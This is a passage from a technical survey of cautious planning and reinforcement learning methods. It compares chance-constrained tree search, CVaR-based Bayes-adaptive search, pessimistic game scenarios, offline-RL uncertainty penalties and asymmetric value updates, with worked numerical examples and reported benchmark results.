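CC-POMCP searches with one value of λ at a time, and while that value is wrong, it explores the wrong parts of the tree. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) found in *Threshold UCT* that this often made it far too cautious. They also showed that CC-POMCP updates its remaining budget the same way whichever outcome of an action occurred, so it can exceed the limit.

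Their own planner, T-UCT, doesn't use a λ. Each node stores a curve of the best expected reward for each expected cost, and the backup combines the children's curves. To choose an action, the planner finds the corners of the curve just below and just above the limit, and mixes their actions so that the expected cost equals the limit. In the three-policy example, it would delete the middle policy because the coin toss beats it. It would then choose the bold policy half the time at a limit of 0.5, and one time in five at a limit of 0.2, where the expected gain would be 2.

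Experiments compared T-UCT with CC-POMCP and RAMCP on grid mazes and on a map of Manhattan, where a driver earns 1 point for each maintenance job done and each accepted job that is late adds 0.1 to the loss being limited. In Manhattan, CC-POMCP kept to the limit more often than T-UCT but earned as little as a tenth of the points, because it turned down nearly every job. RAMCP earned well when it kept to the limit, but in the large mazes it kept to the limit in at most half of the settings where the limit was above zero, compared with 80 to 100% for T-UCT.

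T-UCT's average cost was within the limit in about 74% of the Manhattan settings. Kurečka and his co-authors also report that every setting passed a test that requires only that the true cost be clearly less than 0.05 above the limit. The theorem that T-UCT comes arbitrarily close to respecting the limit assumes enough simulations, and T-UCT ran about 390 per decision in Manhattan.

### Learned failure estimates

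*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) limits the probability of failure in partly observed problems. A neural network estimates the value of a situation, the most promising actions, and the probability of failing later. If p is the chance of failing on this step and p′ the chance of failing afterwards, the planner combines them as p + (1 − p)p′, with an optional discount on p′. Without the discount, a 1% chance now and a 2% chance later give a total of 2.98%.

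The planner averages these estimates over its simulations, so, as with any mean backup, exploratory mistakes make an action look more dangerous than it is. Sometimes no action appears to meet the limit, so ConstrainedZero adapts the limit at each node. It raises the limit by η(1 − Δ) whenever an action's estimated risk exceeds the current limit and lowers it by ηΔ otherwise, where Δ is the user's target and η is a small step size. With a target of 1%, each increase is 99 times as large as each decrease. The limit can rise above the target but never falls below it.

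| Problem | Target | With adaptation: failures, return | Fixed limit: failures, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a position from noisy readings | 1% | 1%, 13.07 | 66%, 27.47 |
| Avoiding another aircraft | 1% | 0%, −0.74 | 3%, −1.00 |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 5% | 5%, 2.62 | 69%, 6.18 |

A stricter rule led to far more failures, probably because of how the program applies the limit. It multiplies the score of any action over the limit by zero. If every action is over the limit, they all score zero, and the search can't distinguish a slightly risky action from a disastrous one.

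Each figure comes from 100 runs, which is a small sample for a target of 1%. A planner with a true failure rate of 4% would still fail at most once in about 9% of such tests.

Moss and colleagues also ran BetaZero, the planner that ConstrainedZero extends, on the position-finding problem with failure penalties between 10 and 1,000, which is the most relevant comparison for amplification. BetaZero did well at some settings, but finding them required trying a range of penalties and measuring the failure rate of each. ConstrainedZero reached the 1% target without this search, and with a better return than on BetaZero's trade-off curve.

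### Stating a failure rate or choosing a multiplier

People outside the field already use failure rates. Moss and his co-authors mention aviation and finance, where regulations or contracts often set one. A multiplier doesn't correspond to a particular failure rate, because the rate it leads to depends on the gains available. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs* (2022), which extends the method of Lee and colleagues to continuous problems, likewise says that the drawback of including costs in the reward is having to choose weights.

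Suppose three routes have failure probabilities of 0, 1% and 5% and gains of 0, 10 and 20 points. With a penalty of 300 points per failure, the routes are worth 0, 7 and 5, so the planner takes the 1% route. If the designer doubles the gains but forgets to double the penalty, the routes are worth 0, 17 and 25, so the planner takes the 5% route. If the planner instead maximizes gain with the failure probability limited to 1%, it takes the 1% route in both cases.

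A limit also lets the planner make small sacrifices. A planner with α = 50,000 won't take the door that loses 1 point and leads to a room with 1,000 points, but a planner allowed to lose up to 1 point can. In a deterministic game, such a large α works much like a limit of zero.

The disadvantage of a limit is that the planner will take as much risk as the limit allows. In Pong, CC-POMCP's costs were 99.9 under a limit of 100 and 50.0 under a limit of 50. A planner with a 1% limit will accept a 1% chance of a crash to gain a thousandth of a point if nothing better is available, whereas with a penalty of 1,000 points per crash it would accept that chance only for a gain of at least 10 points. Using both would make sense, with a penalty that reflects how bad a failure is and a limit as a backstop.

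The user also has to know what the failure rate is averaged over. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) lets the user set a failure level for a robot, but guarantees it only on average over the problems the robot may face, not for each one. A robot that always crashes in one type of room would satisfy a 5% limit if that type made up 5% of its tasks and it never crashed elsewhere.

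### When no policy meets the limit

If every available policy breaks the limit, the constrained problem has no solution, but the planner must still choose an action. For example, if the lowest possible expected loss is 0.3 and the limit is 0.1, every policy exceeds the limit by at least 0.2, so a program that adjusts λ by this excess keeps raising it. As λ grows, the planner comes to minimize losses first and use gains only to break ties, as it does from the start when α = 50,000. CC-POMCP stops raising λ when it reaches its upper bound.

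The other planners handle the case explicitly. RAlph replaces the limit with the lowest risk achievable in its tree and maximizes the payoff at that level. T-UCT plays the action with the lowest expected future cost. ConstrainedZero keeps its adapted limit between the lowest and highest estimated risks of the actions it has tried, so at least one action always qualifies. None of these algorithms halts planning or warns the user when the stated limit no longer holds.

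The simple planner that Lee and his co-authors used for comparison shows how much the fallback matters. It rejected every action whose estimated cost was over the limit, and if none was left, it chose at random. Early simulations act poorly and have high costs, so it chose at random nearly all the time. In a test with a rover collecting rocks, its average cost was 12.7 against a limit of 1, while CC-POMCP's was 0.8. In Pong with a limit of 50, the simple planner lost by 21.0 to 0.6.

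## Caution about the model and caution in learning

A planner that multiplies losses or limits its failure rate can act only on losses that its model predicts. If a floor is rotten but the model represents it as sound, the predicted loss is zero, and multiplying it by 50,000 still gives zero. The Atari planners avoided this problem because their simulator was an exact copy of the game. Robots and programs that learn their models from data don't have an exact copy of the world.

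*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes model uncertainty from chance. Model uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about how the world works, and more data reduces it. Chance remains even with a perfect model. For example, rolling a die many times shows whether it is fair, but not what the next roll will be.

One way to handle model uncertainty is to list the plausible models and plan for the worst of them. Suppose a bridge is sound with probability 0.99 and rotten otherwise. Crossing it gains 10 points if it is sound and loses 10 if it is rotten, while taking the road around it gains 1 point. A worst-case planner values crossing at −10 and takes the road, and would do so even if the probability of rot were one in a million. Rigter objects that worst-case planning can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve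 a highly unlikely one. The alternative is to give each model a probability and apply a risk measure.

### An adversary inside the search

A Bayes-adaptive planner starts with a belief, which gives each possible model a probability, and updates it after every result it observes. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced BAMCP, a tree search of this kind that maximizes the average return. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) replaced this objective with CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. Its planner, RA-BAMCP, treats the problem as a game against an adversary that alters probabilities. The adversary may make any complete sequence of events up to 1/τ times as likely, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. The average return under the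 most harmful change equals the CVaR.

For example, suppose the bridge is rotten with probability 0.1, and a rotten bridge breaks half the time. Crossing safely gains 10 points and falling loses 10, so the chance of a fall is 5% and the average return is 9. With τ = 20%, the adversary can make a fall five times as likely, which raises its probability to 25% and lowers the average return to 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. The CVaR formula gives the same answer, because a quarter of the worst 20% of outcomes are falls and the rest are safe crossings.

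The adversary can reach a 25% chance of the bridge breaking in more than one way. It can raise the probability of rot to 50% and change nothing else, or raise it to 25% and make a rotten bridge certain to break. Rigter and colleagues prove that one budget always covers both kinds of change, so the planner guards against a wrong model and bad luck.

The search tree repeats three layers of nodes:

1. At an agent node, the program picks an action with UCT's score.
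2. At an adversary node, it picks the set of altered probabilities that has given the lowest average return so far, with a bonus for sets it has rarely tried.
3. At a chance node, it draws the next state from the altered probabilities. The new history determines the belief at the next agent node.

After each simulation, the program updates every node on the path with a mean backup. It also tracks the adversary's budget, which is the most it can multiply probabilities by over the rest of the path. If the budget is 5 and the adversary triples the probability of the event that then occurs, the budget falls to 5/3. If it halves that probability, the budget rises to 10.

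There are infinitely many ways to alter the probabilities, so the program starts each adversary node with one random alteration and adds more as the search revisits the node. It chooses the additions by fitting a curve to the results so far and estimating which untried alteration would do the most harm. Choosing them at random gave worse results for the same computing time.

Rigter and colleagues tested the planner on two problems. They did 2,000 runs for each setting and drew a new model from the belief for every run. In a betting game, the player starts with 10 units and has six rounds to bet, with an unknown chance of winning that is expected to be about 91%. In a driving problem, a car earns 80 points for arriving and loses points for travel time, and it has to discover the speeds of four types of road.

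| Problem | Planner | Worst 3% | Worst 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | BAMCP | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 |
| Betting | RA-BAMCP, τ = 20% | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 |
| Betting | RA-BAMCP, τ = 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving | BAMCP | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Driving | RA-BAMCP, τ = 20% | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Driving | RA-BAMCP, τ = 3% | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

In the betting game, the planner with τ = 3% almost stopped betting and kept its 10 units. With τ = 20%, it raised the worst fifth of results by 3 units, only about twice the standard error of that difference, and lowered the average by 12.5 units. The driving results are stronger evidence. The same setting raised the worst fifth of those results by 6.3 points, but it also lowered the average by 11.8 points.

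Another planner in the comparison averaged the models and then planned for the CVaR of the averaged model. In the betting game with τ = 3%, it ended with nothing in the worst 3% of runs. Rigter and colleagues explain that averaging the models underestimates the chance of losing repeatedly. In the averaged model, each round is lost with probability 1/11, so the probability of six losses in a row is about one in 1.8 million. Under the actual belief, a first loss suggests that the game is a bad one, and the chance of losing the next round rises to 55%. The probability of six losses in a row is then 1.9%.

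In the betting game, RA-BAMCP came close to the results of approximate value iteration, which estimates the values of all situations in advance. That took 8,620 seconds, while RA-BAMCP's search took about 79 seconds per game with τ = 20%, so the search saves time only for fewer than about 110 games. But value iteration scales too poorly for the driving problem, so Rigter and colleagues could not test it there.

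The search has to compute the belief at every node, which rules out complicated sets of models. The adversary also has the same weakness as amplification, in that it can only multiply. If every model in the belief assigns zero probability to the bridge breaking, the adversary can't make it break, however large its budget.

### Writing dangers into the model

A designer who knows what could go wrong can add it to the simulation by hand. *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (Osogami and Takahashi, 2019) does this for Pommerman, a game in which two teams of two players fight with bombs on an 11-by-11 board. A bomb explodes ten steps after a player places it, and a program has 100 milliseconds to choose each action. Four players with six actions each have 1,296 joint moves per step, so a full search of ten steps would cover about 10³¹ sequences. A rival tree search, written in C++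 for speed, looked two steps ahead on average. A search that shallow reaches only the explosions of bombs that are about to go off, so amplifying negative rewards can't account for later ones.

Osogami and Takahashi's planner branches only on the first step. For each first move, it then follows a single simulated future for at least ten more steps, in which each of the other players simultaneously moves to every position it could reach. This is harsher than the worst case in the real game, where one player can't block two exits at once. Because there is only one future per first move, the planner has time to follow it until the bombs explode. It then counts the combinations of place and time from which its own player could survive to the end. It scores actions higher when they leave many such combinations for its own team and few for its opponents.

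One setting, the pessimism level, is the number of steps for which the other players keep spreading out. Osogami and Takahashi ran 1,000 matches at each level against the same planner with the level set to 0:

| Pessimism level | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.8% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 4.2% | 22.7% |

At level 0, the planner played a copy of itself and won 36.9% of matches. At level 4, it lost less often than at level 3, but it also won less often because more matches ended in a draw. The planner used level 3 in the 2018 contest, a setting that was tuned by having the program play against itself.

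Two programs of this kind came first and third in that contest. In 2,000 later matches against the runner-up, they won 49% and lost 27%. They differ from the runner-up in many ways besides pessimism, including the programming language, so the comparison between levels is better evidence for the idea.

The pessimistic future still contains only the dangers its designers included. For example, after the first step it leaves out the possibility that another player kicks a bomb across the board. Osogami and Takahashi accept such gaps because they want to rank the available actions, and they don't claim that the simulated future gives a lower bound on how well the player will do.

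### Penalizing doubt about the model

In many problems nobody can list the dangers, but a program can estimate where its model is unreliable. These estimates matter most in offline reinforcement learning, where the program learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. A program that searches a learned model for the best plan tends to pick plans that rely on the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts a large gain in a situation missing from the recordings, the program will choose a plan that leads there.

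Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every reward in the model:

r̃ = r̂ − λu

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty of the prediction, and λ is the penalty per unit of uncertainty. To estimate u, MOPO trains several neural networks separately on the same data. Each network predicts a range of possible next states, and u is the width of the widest range.

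Suppose action A has a predicted gain of 5 and u = 0.1, and action B has a predicted gain of 3 and no uncertainty. An amplifying planner picks A at any α, since neither action has a negative reward. MOPO picks B when λ exceeds 20. However, if the model predicts a loss of 1 point with no uncertainty, MOPO counts that loss as 1 point and will accept it for a gain of 2.

A designer could combine the rules, but the order would matter. Most rewards in a game are zero. If a program subtracts an uncertainty penalty of 0.001 from a zero reward and then multiplies negative rewards by 50,000, the reward becomes -50. The planner would then avoid steps with even slight uncertainty. Amplifying the predicted reward first and subtracting the penalty afterwards prevents this.

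MOPO's penalty has a theoretical basis that α lacks. Suppose every reward lies between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so every state's value lies between −100 and 100. If u is at least the sum of the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities of the next state, those errors can change the expected value of that state by at most 100u, or 99u after discounting. With λ = 99, the return the program calculates is therefore never higher than the true average return. In general, λ = γr_max / (1 − γ), where r_max is the largest absolute reward.

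In practice, u comes from neural networks and carries no such guarantee, so Yu and colleagues let the user tune λ. If all the networks are confident in the same mistake, the penalty is close to zero just where it is needed. The width of the predicted range also includes ordinary chance, so MOPO penalizes random outcomes even in familiar situations.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. The program compares the predictions of four networks. If any two differ by more than a set threshold, it treats the action as leading to a state called HALT, which has no exit and brings a fixed negative reward on every step. HALT works much like the Atari death penalty, except that unfamiliar territory triggers it instead of a lost life. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the gradual penalty because it lets a plan cross a small unfamiliar stretch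 and return to known ground.

Both programs train a policy in the altered model and don't search a tree. But Kidambi and colleagues point out that the altered model would work with other planning methods, including search.

The usual test for these programs is D4RL, a collection of recordings that includes simulated walking robots. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. Over 12 sets of recordings, MOPO averaged 36.7, while MBPO, the program it builds on, has no penalty and averaged 23.5. The penalty raised the score in 11 of the 12 sets, although scores varied a lot between the six training runs. MOReL averaged 64.4, but it trains its policy differently, so this doesn't show that a cutoff is better than a gradual penalty.

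Even with the penalty, MOPO could do better than the behavior in its data. In one test, it had recordings of a robot running and had to make the robot run and jump as high as possible. The best recording scored 1,809 on the new task, MOPO scored 4,017, and MBPO scored 2,971.

Later work uses both ideas. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses penalized rewards in a tree search that draws rewards and next states from several learned models. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to a different training method to train policies for real robots.

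*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated path at the first unreliable step, as MOReL does, but gives a reward of 0 from then on, so the designer does not have to choose the size of a penalty. However, the effect again depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. In a task that subtracts 1 point per step, the program would have a reason to seek out situations where its model is least reliable, because the losses stop there.

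### When the penalty is too large

A penalty for uncertainty can make a program stick to a poor choice because it is familiar. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. Networks trained on them disagree roughly ten times as much about the second machine as about the first, so a program with a large enough λ always plays the first, even if the second pays every time.

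Their alternative, a program called NEUBAY, is close to BAMCP. It trains on many learned models to get the highest average return, and it has a memory, so it can adapt to whichever model fits. With the slot machines, it tries the second one for a while and then settles on the better of the two. If the second machine is worse, it loses a little reward by trying it. NEUBAY is still cautious in one way, because it stops a simulated path where its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings. From there it relies on its own estimate of the value still to come.

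Ni and colleagues then added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and varied its size. In this table, λ is the penalty for a step with the average uncertainty of the recordings:

| Test | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, D4RL | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking robots, NeoRL | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand and arm | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Robot ant in a maze | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

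A small penalty made no difference to the average score on the first test, and a large one lowered the average on all four. There were some big exceptions. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favours λ = 0 (no penalty), because Ni and colleagues tuned the program's other settings without a penalty and kept them when they added one.

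More cautious programs still have the best averages. VIPO, a 2025 program by Chen and colleagues, scored 83.6 on the D4RL walking robots. LEQ, by Park and Lee, scored 64.9 over all six ant mazes, compared with 28.8 for NEUBAY. NEUBAY did best with recordings of poor behaviour, which a program has little reason to stay close to. So the case against large penalties is fairly good, but it doesn't extend to caution in general.

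### Weighting bad surprises more than good ones

A program can also be cautious without a model, by changing how it learns from experience. Many learning programs store an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from each state s. After each step they compare the estimate with what happened:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The prediction error δ (delta) is positive if the step went better than expected and negative if it went worse. An ordinary program adds a small fraction of δ to V(s). Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, first multiply δ by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative. The number κ (kappa) lies between −1 and 1, and a positive κ makes the program cautious.

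The earlier gamble with an even chance of 100 points or nothing shows the effect. The estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

(1 − κ)(100 − V) = (1 + κ)V

which gives V = 50(1 − κ). With κ = 0.2 the estimate settles at 40. A win then has an error of +60, which the program shrinks to 48, and a loss has an error of −40, which it enlarges to −48. For any higher κ, the program prefers a sure 40 points to the gamble. Amplification leaves the gamble's value at 50, as before.

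The rules also differ when a loss is certain. If a step always loses 1 point, the estimate reaches −1, the errors fall to zero, and κ no longer has any effect. With amplification, the same step is worth −50,000.

| Choice | Plain average | κ = 0.5 | α = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 100 or nothing | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Certain loss of 1 | −1 | −1 | −50,000 |
| 99% chance of +10, otherwise −10 | 9.8 | 9.4 | −4,990.1 |

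In a deterministic game, Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule wouldn't change which path a fully trained program prefers. In a game with random events, the rule's estimate never falls below the worst possible result, however close κ is to 1.

For a gamble between a gain and a loss, the ratio (1 + κ) / (1 − κ) acts much like α. In the last row of the table, the program chooses a sure point once this ratio exceeds 81, while a program that amplifies negative rewards does so once α exceeds 89. A ratio of 50,000 would need κ = 0.99996. The program would then learn from better-than-expected results 25,000 times as slowly as an ordinary program, and one unlucky result early in training could keep an estimate low for a very long time.

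LEQ, which did well in the ant mazes, applies a similar lopsided weighting to returns from a learned model. When the model's simulated futures for an action differ, LEQ gives the worse ones more weight in its estimate. This penalizes uncertainty about the model without measuring it separately.

### Clipped rewards

Amplified rewards don't suit every learning program. DQN, the Atari program that Bandres and colleagues used for comparison, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This clipping let the same settings work in games with very different scores. If a program amplifies first and clips afterwards, it loses the amplification:

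| Event | Raw reward | Amplified | Amplified, then clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting an alien | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Losing a point | −1 | −50,000 | −1 |
| Losing a life, no change in score | 0 | −500,000 | −1 |

Clipping preserves part of the penalty for dying, because −1 is still worse than 0. In Breakout, the program would still learn from a clipped penalty that missing the ball is bad. DQN already had some information about deaths, because its training treated losing a life as the end of the game.

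Clipping can also produce caution, because it shrinks large gains. In Space Invaders, as Bandres and colleagues describe it, a player who shoots an alien and dies gains 5 points and loses 1. After clipping, the gain and the loss are equal. Going through the door loses 1 point and then gains 1,000. Clipping reduces the gain to 1, so going through is worth −1 + 0.99 = −0.01, and a program with clipped rewards stays outside, as the planner with α = 50,000 does.

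### Why a penalty of 500,000 strains a value network

A designer could drop the clipping and train a network on amplified rewards. The network would then have to predict values of a few points in safe states and −500,000 just before a death. The usual training method minimizes the squared error, so each example changes the network's connections in proportion to its error. An unexpected death changes them 100,000 times as much as an unexpected alien. Since the same connections serve all states, that change also shifts the estimates for states unrelated to the death.

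Limiting how much each example can change the estimate, as DQN did, slows learning instead. Even if every update moved the estimate by a full point, reaching the right value would take 500,000 updates.

Precision is also a problem. A network accurate to 0.1% of its range would be off by 500 points, enough to hide any ordinary gain. The standard 16-bit format can't hold the values at all, because its largest number is 65,504. The common alternative bfloat16 has a wider range, but neighbouring numbers near 500,000 are 2,048 apart. Dividing all rewards by 500,000 brings the values into range but reduces the reward for an alien to 0.00001.

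A better design is to have the network predict gains and losses separately and multiply by α only when choosing an action. The training targets stay small, since a death counts as 10 lost points. But α still multiplies any error in the predicted losses. To distinguish two actions that differ by 5 points, the program would have to predict their losses to within 0.0001 of a point. ConstrainedZero, the planner with a limit on failures, also learns a separate estimate of danger, but it compares that estimate with a limit instead of multiplying it. A small error therefore matters only for actions close to the limit.
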